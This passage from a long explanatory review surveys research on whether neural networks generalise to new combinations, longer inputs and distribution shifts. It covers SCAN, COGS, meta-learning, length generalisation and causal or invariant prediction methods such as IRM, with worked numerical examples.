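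In 2025, Claas Beger, Mitchell and colleagues asked models to solve a set of simpler ARC-style puzzles and state the rule behind each answer. Some models matched people's accuracy when the grids were given as text, but their rules relied on surface patterns more often than people's did and captured the intended idea less often. When the grids were given as images, the models' accuracy dropped sharply, yet they often stated the intended rule and then failed to apply it. Accuracy alone would therefore overrate the models' grasp of the relation with text and underrate it with images.

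## Can networks combine known parts in new ways and over more steps?

An ABA rule can apply to new words because the pattern stays the same. People can also handle new arrangements of familiar parts. Someone who knows what "twice" means and has just learned the verb "dax" can immediately follow the instruction "dax twice". This is compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of parts that each occurred in training. Length generalisation is the ability to handle inputs or chains of steps longer than any in training. Fodor and Pylyshyn had argued that nothing in an associative network guarantees such abilities, and later researchers built tests to see whether trained networks have them.

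### "Jump twice"

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands in simplified English, each with one correct sequence of actions. "Jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP, and "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. Lake and Baroni trained 180 variants of recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time. The table gives the best variant's accuracy on each test.

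| What was new in the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Sequences of 24 to 48 actions, after training on at most 22 | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" inside longer commands | 90.3% |
| "Jump" inside longer commands | 1.2% |

In the last two tests, the training data included the bare command many times, along with the longer commands built from other actions. "Turn left" had an advantage because its action, LTURN, also appears in the answers to commands such as "walk left", whereas JUMP appeared only as the answer to "jump".

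The networks' internal vectors help explain the failure. In a typical run, the vector for "run" was close to those for "look" and "walk", with cosine similarities of 0.73 and 0.65 (1 means two vectors point the same way). The closest training command to "jump" had a similarity of only 0.15. The network had apparently learned to apply "twice" to things that resembled "run", and "jump" did not resemble it. Adding longer commands with "jump" to the training data raised accuracy gradually, to 38.3% with eight of them and 88.4% with 32, whereas a learner that had found the rule for "twice" would need far fewer.

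Even the successes were odd. One network could handle "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. Lake and Baroni themselves accepted that seeing "jump" only on its own gives a network little evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. Failures also vary between types of network. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), convolutional networks did better on SCAN than recurrent ones, but their errors were not systematic, so they had not fully mastered any of the rules.

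### Hedgehogs in a new role

*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) brought the test closer to ordinary English. The network has to translate a sentence into a logical formula. In the formula for "A hedgehog ate the cake", x₁ is a hedgehog, x₄ is the cake, and x₂ is an act of eating in which x₁ is the eater and x₄ is the food.

Some test sentences put a known word into a known structure for the first time. For example, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject in training but is the object in the test sentence "The baby liked the hedgehog". Other test sentences need a new structure. Phrases such as "the cake on the plate" appear only as objects in training, but a similar phrase is the subject of the test sentence "The cake on the table burned". Transformers and recurrent networks trained from scratch scored 96–99% on ordinary test sentences but only 16–35% on the 21 kinds of new combination. Almost all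 their successes on these combinations involved known structures, and accuracy on new structures was zero or close to it. Making the transformer five times larger did not help.

*ReCOGS* (2023) objects that incidental details of the formulas strongly affect the scores, so a low score need not mean that a model has misunderstood the sentence. For example, COGS numbers its variables by word position, so the burning is x₂ in "The cake burned" but x₅ in "The cake on the table burned". A network could grasp who did what and still get the numbers wrong. But misnumbering can't explain every failure. In sentences nested more deeply than any in training, only 0.5% of the errors had the right structure and wrong numbers.

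### When adding up the parts is enough

The hedgehog and "jump" failures may not be due only to poor representations, in which the parts of an input are not cleanly separated. In *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) study a representation that is as favourable as possible. Inputs consist of parts, such as a colour and a shape, and the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many parts they share. A kernel predictor learns the answers from this fixed representation. For inputs with two parts, they prove that the prediction for an unseen pair is always the sum of two numbers, one for each part.

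Suppose the training values are 3 for the pair (1,1), 5 for (1,2) and 4 for (2,1), and the representation encodes only the individual parts.

1. Count the shared parts as the similarity. Each pair then has a similarity of 2 to itself, and (1,1) has a similarity of 1 to both of the others.
2. The weights that reproduce the training values are −1.5 for (1,1), 3.25 for (1,2) and 2.75 for (2,1).
3. The new pair (2,2) shares one part with (1,2), one with (2,1) and none with (1,1), so the prediction is 3.25 + 2.75 = 6.

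The result is 4 + 5 − 3 = 6. In training, changing the first part from 1 to 2 added 1, and changing the second added 2. The predictor adds both changes to the starting value of 3.

The same arithmetic fails if the parts interact. If the target is XOR, with training values of 0, 1 and 1, the prediction for (2,2) is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, but the true value is 0.

An additive predictor can't represent sameness either, for a similar reason. Suppose the output should be positive when two items belong to the same group and negative when they don't. If A and B are from different groups, f₁(A) + f₂(A) and f₁(B) + f₂(B) must be positive, while f₁(A) + f₂(B) and f₁(B) + f₂(A) must be negative. This is impossible because the first two sums have the same total as the last two. The predictor can memorise which training pairs match, but it can't use A = B and B = C to work out that A = C.

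### Memorisation leaks and shortcuts

Most networks also have units that respond to whole pairs. These units help a network fit its training data but contribute nothing to its prediction for an unseen pair. If whole pairs count as much as individual parts in the example above, each pair has a similarity of 3 to itself. The weights become 0, 5/3 and 4/3, and the prediction for (2,2) drops from 6 to 3.

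Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak. For a family of addition tasks with values centred on zero, they show that the leak multiplies every new answer by the same factor:

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

Here S is the share of the representation that encodes each individual part, and p is the number of values that training paired with every other value. With S = 0.4 and p = 1, new answers are two-thirds of their correct values. Raising p to 3 brings them to about 86%. These results are the same whether the new values lie inside or outside the training range, because the predictor treats values as separate symbols.

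They then trained ordinary deep networks on pairs of images, with a hidden number for each kind of image and the sum as the target. Answers for new pairs were too small by a roughly constant factor, as predicted. The shrinkage was worse when two digits were close together in the image, which made the network more likely to encode them as a pair. It was milder with a larger training set.

In another of their tasks, a context signal determines which of two features gives the answer. The task has an additive solution, but networks may still miss it. In the hardest version, the context alone predicts the answer for two-thirds of the training examples. The deep networks relied on it and did worse than chance on new combinations. This is the same problem as in the waterbird example, except that the signal here is a legitimate part of the task.

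The theorem covers only fixed representations, and Lippl and Stachenfeld did not test large language models. Networks that learn new features can overcome its limits, much as some of Gray's transformers recovered a missing XOR entry when later steps provided evidence about it.

### Compositional vectors in language models

A representation can have clean parts and still generalise badly, so evidence about a model's vectors doesn't settle how the model will behave. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence about the vectors. Adding up word vectors can't distinguish "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John", so the researchers tried a formula that combines each word's vector with a vector for its role, such as subject or object, and then adds up the results.

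The formula closely approximated the internal representations of seven language models. When the researchers replaced a model's representation with the formula's version, the model's behaviour stayed largely the same. When they edited the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" to move "clever" from the subject to the object, the model behaved as if its input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

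The formula even worked for pairings that the researchers had left out when fitting it, such as those with "scientist" as the subject. But the language model had almost certainly seen many sentences about what scientists do, so the result shows that it encodes these pairings in the same way as others, not that it can handle pairings it has never seen.

### Practice at combining

A network might combine parts better if training rewarded it for doing so. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, trained a transformer with only 1.4 million weights on 100,000 small artificial languages. For each language, the network received worked examples and had to follow new instructions. "Dax" might mean a red circle and "fep" "three times", so "dax fep" would give three red circles. The meanings changed from language to language, so the network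 had to work them out from the examples in its input.

The researchers tested 25 people and the network on a language new to both. The people answered correctly 80.7% of the time, and the network 82.4% of the time when its answers were sampled. When the researchers took the highest-probability answer instead, the best of ten trained networks was always right. The network also made some of the same mistakes as people, which is to be expected because its training included typical human mistakes at about the rate people make them.

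The method nearly solved the "jump" test. An ordinary transformer got 99.27% of these commands wrong, and one trained with shuffled word meanings got 0.22% wrong. On COGS sentences that put a word into a new role, the error rate fell from 6.08% to 0.87%. Since the ordinary transformer already got about 94% of these sentences right, the lower original COGS scores must have been partly due to how Kim and Linzen trained their networks.

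However, the practised network got everything wrong on SCAN's longer sequences and COGS's new structures. Lake and Baroni concluded that practice works when the new episode resembles the practised ones. The network had practised with unfamiliar words thousands of times, which prepared it for more of them, but its practice on these benchmarks had not prepared it for unfamiliar structures. It did handle some longer instructions in the artificial languages, so different practice might help.

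### Composing facts and comparing them

Whether a network can use a fact in a new combination also depends on what the combination requires. In 2024 Boshi Wang and colleagues tested small transformers on two tasks using invented facts. Composition chains two facts. If Ada's teacher is Ben and Ben was born in Cork, then Ada's teacher was born in Cork. Comparison uses two facts side by side. If Ada is 40 and Ben is 55, then Ben is older. The transformers had to answer without writing down any steps.

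At first the transformers fitted the training questions but failed on new ones. With much longer training, they began to answer new questions too, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. But some facts had appeared in training only on their own, never in a question that needed two facts. The transformers learned to compare these facts but not to compose them.

Wang and colleagues traced the difference to where the network stored the facts:

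1. In composition, the earlier layers look up Ada's teacher, and the later layers then look up Ben's birthplace.
2. The second lookup works only if the fact about Ben is available in the later layers. A fact that occurs only on its own never needs a second lookup, so training has no reason to store it there.
3. In comparison, the earlier layers look up both ages at the same time and the later layers compare them. Both facts are already where the network needs them.

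They tested this explanation by making different layers share weights, so that both lookups could use the same stored facts. The model then began to compose the isolated facts too. Shared weights had solved Marcus's copying task for a similar reason.

### When is a combination really new?

A test can hold out a combination of known parts without requiring the network to do anything new. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of functions that transform strings of letters. Sorting a string and then finding its most frequent letter gives the same result as finding the most frequent letter directly, so a network that has learned one of these sequences already has the answers to the other.

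They trained small transformers to apply sequences of such functions and tested them on unseen sequences. Some models gave only the final answer, and others also wrote out the result of each function. The models that gave only the final answer were sometimes nearly perfect on new sequences and sometimes got none right. Their accuracy depended largely on how many of the test sequences had an equivalent in training. It rose from almost zero when none did to roughly 80% when all did.

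The clearest result came from random lookup tables, which replace each letter with another. Two different sequences of tables almost never have the same overall effect. The direct models scored zero on unseen sequences, even those with only two tables, while the step-by-step models were almost perfect.

Test scores depend heavily on how much overlap with the training data a designer removes. When Pruthi and colleagues counted two sequences as equivalent only if their outputs matched on at least 95% of inputs, direct models scored 84% on a test that supposedly had no equivalents in training. When they lowered the threshold to 1%, the score fell to 4%. But two sequences that agree on only 1% of inputs are hardly the same function, so the stricter test may also have removed sequences that were merely similar.

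The zero score on lookup tables may also improve with longer training. Wang and colleagues' transformers learned to combine facts without written steps, but only after training continued far past the point where they fitted the training data. Pruthi and colleagues stopped training roughly at that point.

When a test on ARC-style grid puzzles holds out a new order of steps, the order should affect the result. Recolouring a shape and then reflecting it produces the same grid as reflecting it and then recolouring it. Training a network on one of these orders and holding out the other is therefore a weaker test than using "move right, then turn" and "turn, then move right", which generally produce different grids. Even with the better test, a correct answer wouldn't show whether the network could reuse either step in another puzzle.

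Pruthi and colleagues found a similar effect in a larger model, Llama3-8B, which became much better at predicting the output of computer programs when its fine-tuning data included other programs that did the same job. It improved only slightly on jobs that were missing from the data. Replacing the programs' names with random strings did not change this pattern, so the model was not simply matching names to answers.

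### Scale and coverage

In 2025, Florian Redhardt and colleagues reported a more encouraging result. Standard networks generalised to new combinations once the networks and their training data were large enough, provided that training covered the range of tasks well. The researchers also proved that the number of units a network needs grows only in proportion to the number of parts. A lookup table would need an entry for every combination, and ten parts that can each be present or absent give 1,024 combinations. In the networks that succeeded, a weighted sum of the hidden activity could identify which parts a task contained.

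Coverage depends on where each function appears in training as well as whether it appears. If a function always comes first in training and last in the test, a network may have learned to use it only at the start. When Pruthi and colleagues systematically varied the functions' positions, accuracy fell steadily as the positions in training and testing diverged, whether or not the models wrote out their steps.

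These findings are reasonably consistent. Scale helps a network find a shared rule when that rule is the best way to fit all the data. It can't make up for data that leave the rule undetermined, as when "jump" never occurs with any other word. It is still unclear how many combinations a large model has to see before its training data cover the rest, and this is hard to determine for language models whose training data are secret.

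### Errors over many steps

Combining more parts usually takes more steps, and each step can go wrong. Nouha Dziri and colleagues studied this in 2023 using multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem of choosing numbers from a list. They drew each calculation as a graph, with one point for each intermediate result, to measure its depth and width. GPT-4 got 59% of products of two three-digit numbers right. A fine-tuned GPT-3 multiplied numbers of the sizes in its training set almost perfectly but failed on larger ones, even when it had learned to write out the steps.

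When a model got a problem right, pieces of the calculation were more likely to have appeared in its training data. Dziri and colleagues concluded that models match fragments of calculations from their training data instead of learning the whole procedure. This agrees with the holes in GPT-2's addition table, where success depended on whether each step had appeared in training.

They also gave a theoretical reason for failure on long problems. If each step is right with probability p, errors are independent, and one wrong step ruins the answer, the chance of getting all n steps right is pⁿ. At 99% per step, a chain of 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time.

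Under this formula, small improvements in accuracy per step have large effects. At 99.9% per step, the same chain succeeds about 90% of the time, and a chain of about 1,000 steps succeeds 37% of the time. The formula also assumes that errors are final, but a model that checks its work can correct some of them, just as someone who multiplies two numbers in two different ways can start again if the results disagree. The chance of an error that the checks miss still grows with the number of steps. Dziri and colleagues tested old models, so their results are weak evidence about later systems trained to reason at length.

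### Why longer inputs are hard

The practised transformer failed on SCAN's longer sequences, and the recurrent networks got most of them wrong. Part of the problem is that networks stop too early. In COGS, 90.3% of the errors on deeply nested sentences came from ending the formula too soon. When Lake and Baroni gave their best SCAN network the correct length of each answer, its accuracy on longer sequences rose from 20.8% to 60.2%, so stopping at the wrong point accounted for much of its failure, but not all.

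Fine-tuning a larger pretrained model does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on SCAN in the usual way, and it got only 11.9% of the longer sequences right. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model produced eight answers to each command and training made the better ones more likely. Accuracy rose to 18.5% when only a perfect answer earned a reward, and to 23.4% when the reward also gave partial credit for the right actions and the right pattern. On COGS, accuracy rose from 81.1% to at most 83.9%.

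The conventionally trained models tended to reproduce patterns that were common in training, and reinforcement learning reduced this tendency. But its advantage largely disappeared when the researchers gave each model several attempts. The models could evidently already produce many of the right answers, and reinforcement learning mainly made them more likely to do so on the first attempt. Both base models date from 2024 and have eight billion weights or fewer, so much larger ones may behave differently. Dividing up the task can also help a great deal. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues prompted a language model to break each command into shorter ones and translate them in turn, and it got about 99.7% of SCAN's longer sequences right.

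Position encodings also cause trouble. A transformer needs a signal of where each token is, because attention by itself ignores order. With absolute encodings, each position has its own vector. If training inputs have at most 50 tokens, the vector for position 51 has never been trained, which is Marcus's problem with the unused input unit. Relative encodings represent the distance between two tokens, so a rule such as "look at the previous token" works anywhere, but distances longer than any in training are still new. To address this, Anian Ruoss and colleagues in 2023 numbered the tokens of short training inputs with random increasing positions from a much larger range, which trained the network on large position numbers without long inputs. Accuracy on longer inputs rose by 12 percentage points on average across 15 tasks.

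### Which procedures carry over to longer inputs?

Even with suitable position encodings, transformers generalise to longer inputs on some tasks but not others. In 2023, Hattie Zhou and colleagues tried to explain this by writing procedures in a small programming language whose operations correspond to what a transformer's layers can easily do. They conjectured that a transformer tends to generalise to longer inputs on a task if a short program in this language solves the task at every length.

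For example, a network can copy a string with no repeated letters by finding the letter it has just written in the original string and copying the one after it. This works for a string of any length. In "a b a c", though, the letter after "a" could be "b" or "c", so the network has to keep track of its place. In experiments, transformers copied longer strings well when the letters were all different and badly when letters repeated.

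Xinting Huang and colleagues proved a related result in 2024 for an idealised learner that is biased towards solutions that stay simple as the permitted input length grows. For a certain class of tasks, this learner gets all longer inputs right once its training inputs are long enough. Gradient descent may not behave like the idealised learner, but across a range of tasks, the theory correctly predicted which ones real transformers would still perform well on when given longer inputs.

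Changing the format of a task can let a network solve it. Addition is hard partly because the network must line up digits that are far apart in the text. In 2024 Sean McLeish and colleagues gave each digit an encoding of its place within its number. After training on numbers of up to 20 digits, their transformers added 100-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy. Yongchao Zhou and colleagues also trained transformers to add numbers two and a half times as long as those in training, but the result was fragile and varied with the starting weights and the order of the training examples.

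In the preprint *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, Wei (2026) replaced the transformer with a design in which every position follows the same learned rule, looks only at its neighbours, and repeats the rule until nothing changes. People add in columns in a similar way, moving each carry one place to the left. Wei reports perfect addition of million-digit numbers after training on 16 digits. As with the networks that had a built-in minimum, the designer built in much of what lets the procedure extend, and many tasks don't reduce to a rule about neighbours.

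Wei also claims that a network must be perfectly accurate to have learned the rule at all, which is too strict a standard. The people in Lake and Baroni's experiment got about a fifth of the instructions wrong, but hardly anyone would conclude that they had learned no rules.

### Writing out the steps

Writing out intermediate steps can turn one hard problem into many easy ones. Parity, for example, extends Gray's three-bit XOR to strings of any length. It is hard for a transformer to compute directly, but the model can write the running parity after each input digit. For 1 0 1 1, it writes 1, 1, 0, 1, and the last digit is the answer. Each new digit depends only on the digit just written and the next input digit, however long the string is.

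The model still has to find the next digit of the input, which becomes harder as the written steps push it further away. Hattie Zhou and colleagues addressed such problems by adding matching labels to the input and the steps. Without such help, written steps often fail at greater lengths, as they did for Dziri and colleagues. In Pruthi and colleagues' tests, step-by-step models were almost perfect on new sequences of the training length, but when the number of functions changed, they did well only close to that length. Changes in where functions appeared affected models with absolute position encodings more than those with relative encodings.

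### Calling a model repeatedly

Another way to keep each step familiar is to give it a fresh input. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) compared several harnesses in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*. The one that worked best keeps the long text outside the model's input. The model writes a program that cuts the text into short pieces, calls a language model on each piece, and combines the answers. For example, to count how many of several thousand questions are about a place, it can label them in small batches and use ordinary code to add up the labels.

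The researchers trained this system only on short tasks, but it improved on tasks 2 to 64 times longer. The same language model without a harness often scored higher on the short training tasks but improved less on the long ones. Training on questions about one kind of text also improved the system's performance on another kind that needed the same way of dividing up the work.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to each call to the model looking familiar, even though the task as a whole is new. They checked parts of this explanation. On one task, the model labelled the short pieces about as accurately in long problems as in training, and successful programs for long problems closely resembled programs from training. A harness alone was not enough, since with another design the model learned habits, such as writing out long lists by hand, that worked on short tasks but failed on longer ones.

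Here ordinary software does part of the combining. A loop that runs correctly ten times will run correctly ten thousand times, so the network's ability to generalise over length matters less. The network must still find a way to divide the task that works at every length and produces pieces it can handle separately. A long contract in which one clause changes the meaning of another 300 pages earlier would be harder to divide than a set of unrelated questions.

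## Does learning causal structure make a model robust?

When a model is given longer inputs or new combinations, the process that produces the correct answers usually stays the same. In practice, that process often changes too, as when a hospital buys a new scanner or a bank begins lending to people it used to turn away. A model that has learned what causes what might be able to identify which of its old patterns will still hold after such a change.

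### Causal models and interventions

A structural causal model is a set of equations, each of which gives one variable in terms of its direct causes and some random noise. Here is a small one:

- X1 varies at random, with mean 0 and variance 1
- Y = X1 + noise with variance 1
- X2 = Y + noise with variance 0.25

Suppose X1 is a patient's exposure to a toxin, Y is the severity of the resulting disease, and X2 is the strength of a symptom. Each equation describes causation in only one direction. More exposure makes the disease worse, but relieving the symptom doesn't affect the disease.

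An intervention, such as altering the tag on a spring, changes one equation and leaves the others unchanged. If a drug raises X2 to 10, Y keeps its usual distribution, because X2 isn't in Y's equation. But if X2 reaches 10 without any drug, the disease is almost certainly severe.

We usually can't tell from observation alone which equations are right. The correlation between Y and X2 could be just as strong if the symptom caused the disease. The two models differ only in what they predict will happen after an intervention.

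### When the cause is the worse predictor

Suppose a model has to predict Y and we measure its average squared error. Exposure predicts Y with an error variance of 1, and the symptom measures Y with a noise variance of 0.25. The best combination weights the two in inverse proportion to these variances, which gives 0.2 X1 + 0.8 X2. Its error in each case is 0.2 times the noise in Y minus 0.8 times the noise in X2. If the noise in X2 has variance v, the average squared error is therefore

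0.2² × 1 + 0.8² × v = 0.04 + 0.64v.

In training v is 0.25, so the error is 0.2. A predictor that uses only the cause, X1, has an error of 1. Ordinary training will select the first predictor, since its error on the training distribution is five times smaller. The table shows what happens if the symptom later becomes noisier.

| Noise variance in X2 | Error of 0.2 X1 + 0.8 X2 | Error of X1 alone | Lowest possible error after retraining |
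|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (training) | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 5.8 | 1 | 0.9 |

The causal predictor has a lower expected squared error than the two-feature predictor only when the noise variance exceeds 1.5, six times its training value. Above that threshold, its advantage grows without limit as the variance increases. If a drug sets X2 to 10 in a patient with X1 = 0, the two-feature predictor gives 8, although Y still averages 0. Causal predictors therefore protect against large shifts, but they can be less accurate than predictors that also use non-causal features when the shift is mild.

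They also protect only against changes in the other equations. Suppose the toxin becomes twice as harmful, so that Y = 2 X1 + noise. The causal predictor's error rises to 2. The two-feature predictor's error rises only from 0.2 to 0.24, because the symptom still tracks the disease.

### Searching for invariant predictors

An invariant predictor has the same relation to the target across environments, where an environment is a set of data gathered under particular conditions, such as at one hospital. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, used invariance to find causes. Their method tries every subset of the features and keeps the subsets that predict the target equally well and in the same way in every environment.

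Suppose that at a second hospital exposure varies more, with variance 4, and the symptom is noisier, with variance 1. The method would then compare these predictors:

| Features used | Best predictor and its error, first hospital | Best predictor and its error, second hospital | Invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, error 2 | 0, error 5 | No |
| X1 | X1, error 1 | X1, error 1 | Yes |
| X2 | 0.89 X2, error 0.22 | 0.83 X2, error 0.83 | No |
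| Both | 0.2 X1 + 0.8 X2, error 0.2 | 0.5 X1 + 0.5 X2, error 0.5 | No |

Only the true cause survives. With real data, the method relies on statistical tests. It is designed to be cautious, so it identifies as causes only the features that appear in every surviving subset. If the hospitals differed only in how noisy the symptom was, Y would have the same distribution at both. The empty subset would then survive too, so the method would identify no causes. The method therefore needs environments that differ in useful ways.

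Trying every subset is impractical for photographs, because the number of subsets doubles with each extra feature and no single pixel causes anything to be a cow. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, therefore proposed a method, IRM, that learns its own features. Their example has two sets of photographs, one in which 80% of the cows stand on green pasture and one in which 90% do. A network trained on the pooled photographs can rely on the background, as networks do on Waterbirds. But the link between cows and grass is stronger in one set than in the other, which suggests it might not hold elsewhere. IRM looks for features for which the same final predictor is best in every environment, which here means each set of photographs.

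The practical version adds a penalty to the loss:

total loss = sum over environments of [error + λ × (slope)²]

The slope measures how fast the error would change if all the predictor's outputs were multiplied by a number slightly different from 1. It is zero when no rescaling would help. In the toxin example, rescaling can't improve 0.2 X1 + 0.8 X2 under training conditions. With a noise variance of 9, though, multiplying its outputs by about 0.24 minimises the error, so the penalty is large. Rescaling never improves X1 alone. λ sets how much accuracy to give up for invariance.

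IRM compares only the best guesses across environments, so it can also handle a case where the earlier method fails. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, the noise in Y differs between environments. The best guess of Y from X1 is still X1 in every environment, but the errors are larger in some, so a method that requires matching errors would reject the true cause.

### Why ordinary training is hard to beat

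The penalty can enforce invariance only where there are training data, and as with the springs, those data don't determine what happens outside their range. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues modelled data with some stable features and some that vary by environment. They showed that, with linear predictors, IRM can fail to discard the unstable features unless the training environments outnumber them. They also constructed a nonlinear predictor that incurs almost no penalty in training but behaves like an ordinarily trained predictor on almost all inputs from a sufficiently different environment.

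Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, two of the four researchers behind IRM, then compared many such methods on a set of image benchmarks called DomainBed. A network might train on photographs and paintings and be tested on sketches. Neither IRM nor the other methods systematically beat ordinary training on the pooled data once the researchers had tuned everything with equal care. Tuning is particularly difficult here because a suitable λ depends on how different the new environment is, and by assumption nobody has data from it.

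Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give two reasons for results like these. The available environments often don't determine which features are invariant, and even when they do, the invariant features may predict poorly. Their example is a model that diagnoses skin cancer from its causes and two symptoms. If new patients have different skin tones, one symptom may no longer indicate cancer in the same way. If the other is still as informative as before, a model restricted to causes discards useful evidence.

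A few labelled cases from the new environment can help choose between candidate predictors. For linear regression, Kostin and colleagues prove that the number of cases needed is roughly inversely proportional to the difference between the candidates' errors, and that no algorithm can reliably do better. In the toxin example, the difference is 4.8 when the noise variance is 9 but only 0.064 when it is 1.6, so choosing between the predictors would take about 75 times as many cases at the lower variance. Causal knowledge is therefore most useful under large shifts, where a few labels are enough to confirm it. When the candidates' errors are nearly equal, choosing the wrong one adds little error.

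### Causes and effects in real tables

It is hard to say which features are causes in images, but easier in a table of facts about people. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, therefore used 16 tasks based on such tables, covering health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task used different domains for training and testing. For predicting diabetes, for example, the domains were different racial groups.

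They used published research and expert advice to sort the features. For diabetes, they counted education and past smoking as causes, and high blood pressure as an effect. They called obesity and diet "arguably causal", since having diabetes can also change them. They then trained about 42,000 models on different selections of features.

In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature had the highest accuracy in both the old and the new domains, within the margin of error. Their accuracy usually fell no more between domains than that of models that used only causes, and in seven tasks it fell significantly less. The models that used only causes often did little more than predict the most common answer. In five tasks, some features were clearly effects of the outcome being predicted, and adding them to the causes improved accuracy in the new domain in all five.

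Part of this comparison is lopsided because there were sometimes very few clear causes. For hospital mortality, Nastl and Hardt identified only 5 among 7,491 features. But the broader "arguably causal" set had 1,445 features in that task, and across the 16 tasks, models trained on this set did no better than models trained on all the features either. IRM and four related methods did no better than ordinary models trained on the broader set. Nastl and Hardt also tried the method of Peters and colleagues on six tasks, and it identified causes in only one.

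Predicting whether a pupil would answer a question correctly was an odd exception, because models did better in the new domain without the feature recording which skill the question tested. That feature is almost certainly a cause of the outcome, so the exception doesn't support the case for causal predictors.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* that the experiment did not meet the theory's conditions. They examined three tasks with especially large gaps between the causal and all-feature models. Many of the supposed causes were among the features whose relation to the target changed most between domains, such as race and place of birth in predicting income. For many non-causal features, that relation barely changed. They suspect that some features were wrongly labelled, or that unmeasured common causes distorted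 their relation to the target. In their own simulation, the all-feature model performed better than the causal model when the non-causal features kept their relation to the target, and worse when that relation reversed.

This is a good explanation of the result, and it resembles the example of the toxin that became twice as harmful. It is less useful as a defence of choosing features by cause. Nastl and Hardt doubted only that the theory's assumptions hold for data like these. If researchers who consult the medical literature still end up with unstable causes, most people building a model from a table will too. Social scientists are used to this instability. Nastl and Hardt mention, for example, that smaller classes seem to have helped pupils in Tennessee much more than in California.

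The shifts in these tasks may also have been too mild for causal predictors to show their advantage. This fits Nastl and Hardt's simulations, in which causal predictors performed better only after a strong shift. They name two medical prediction problems where causal methods may be worth the effort, one of which involves a change in a hospital's computer system.

### What a robust agent must have learned

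A robust model might have to know causes, even if no current method reliably makes models robust by teaching them causes. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a version of this claim in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. Their agent makes a decision and receives a utility, a score that depends on the decision and the state of the world. Its regret is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible.

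The proof recovers the causal model from changes in the agent's decisions. In a simple case, an agent bets on whether a lawn is wet and wins one point for being right. Turning on the sprinkler wets the lawn with an unknown probability q.

1. Tell the agent that someone will turn on the sprinkler with probability p, and will otherwise make sure the lawn is dry.
2. The chance of a wet lawn is now pq, so an agent with no regret bets on "wet" when pq is more than one half.
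3. Raise p gradually from 0 and note where the agent changes its bet. If it does so at p = 0.625, then 0.625q = 0.5, so q = 0.8.

The agent never stated q, but its bets depend on it. Richens and Everitt show that for almost all decision problems of the kind they consider, asking enough questions like this recovers the complete causal graph, with all its probabilities, for every variable that influences the utility. If the agent has some regret, the recovered model is only approximate. It may also omit weak causal links. An agent that may lose up to 0.02 points could change its bet anywhere between p = 0.6125 and p = 0.6375, which puts q between about 0.78 and 0.82. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to achieve low regret.

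The theorem has demanding conditions:

- The agent must have low regret under every mixture of "local" interventions, which change a variable without regard to the values of the others. This includes interventions on variables that the agent can't observe.
- The best decision must depend on the probabilities in the environment. Otherwise the agent could ignore them.
- The decision must not affect the environment. This holds for bets and classifications but not for a robot moving objects.

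The agent is also told which shift has occurred. This makes the result stronger, because coping with a shift without being told about it is at least as hard and so requires at least as much knowledge.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) is a follow-up about agents that pursue goals over several steps. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites later work that extends the original theorem to decisions that do affect the environment.

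This doesn't imply that ordinary training produces a causal model. The theorem assumes an agent that already copes with all the shifts, and training may never produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data leave undetermined. If a classifier's training data give only the joint frequencies of labels and features, for example, it generally can't learn whether the labels cause the features or the reverse. It then can't learn how to respond to every shift in either of them.

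The theorem also places no constraint on how the agent stores its knowledge. A huge table listing the best bet for every possible shift would satisfy the conditions. Someone could work out the causal model from the table, although no part of it would look like a causal graph. An agent that copes with only a few kinds of shift may need much less causal knowledge. For example, the two-feature predictor does well when the symptom becomes slightly noisier, even though it doesn't represent exposure as a cause or the symptom as an effect.

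### Orbits without gravity

Physics can be used to test whether a model trained only to predict has also found the mechanism. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. Kepler's description is enough to predict an orbit, but Newton's law also applies to falling apples and tides.

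In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, even in systems it was not trained on. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, a simple function of quantities that govern the orbit. This task should have been easy if the model had organised what it learned around Newton's law.

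The model predicted forces poorly. Vafa and colleagues used an equation-searching program to find formulas that described its predictions for five samples of solar systems. The program returned a different formula for each sample, and none resembled Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure found the correct law every time.

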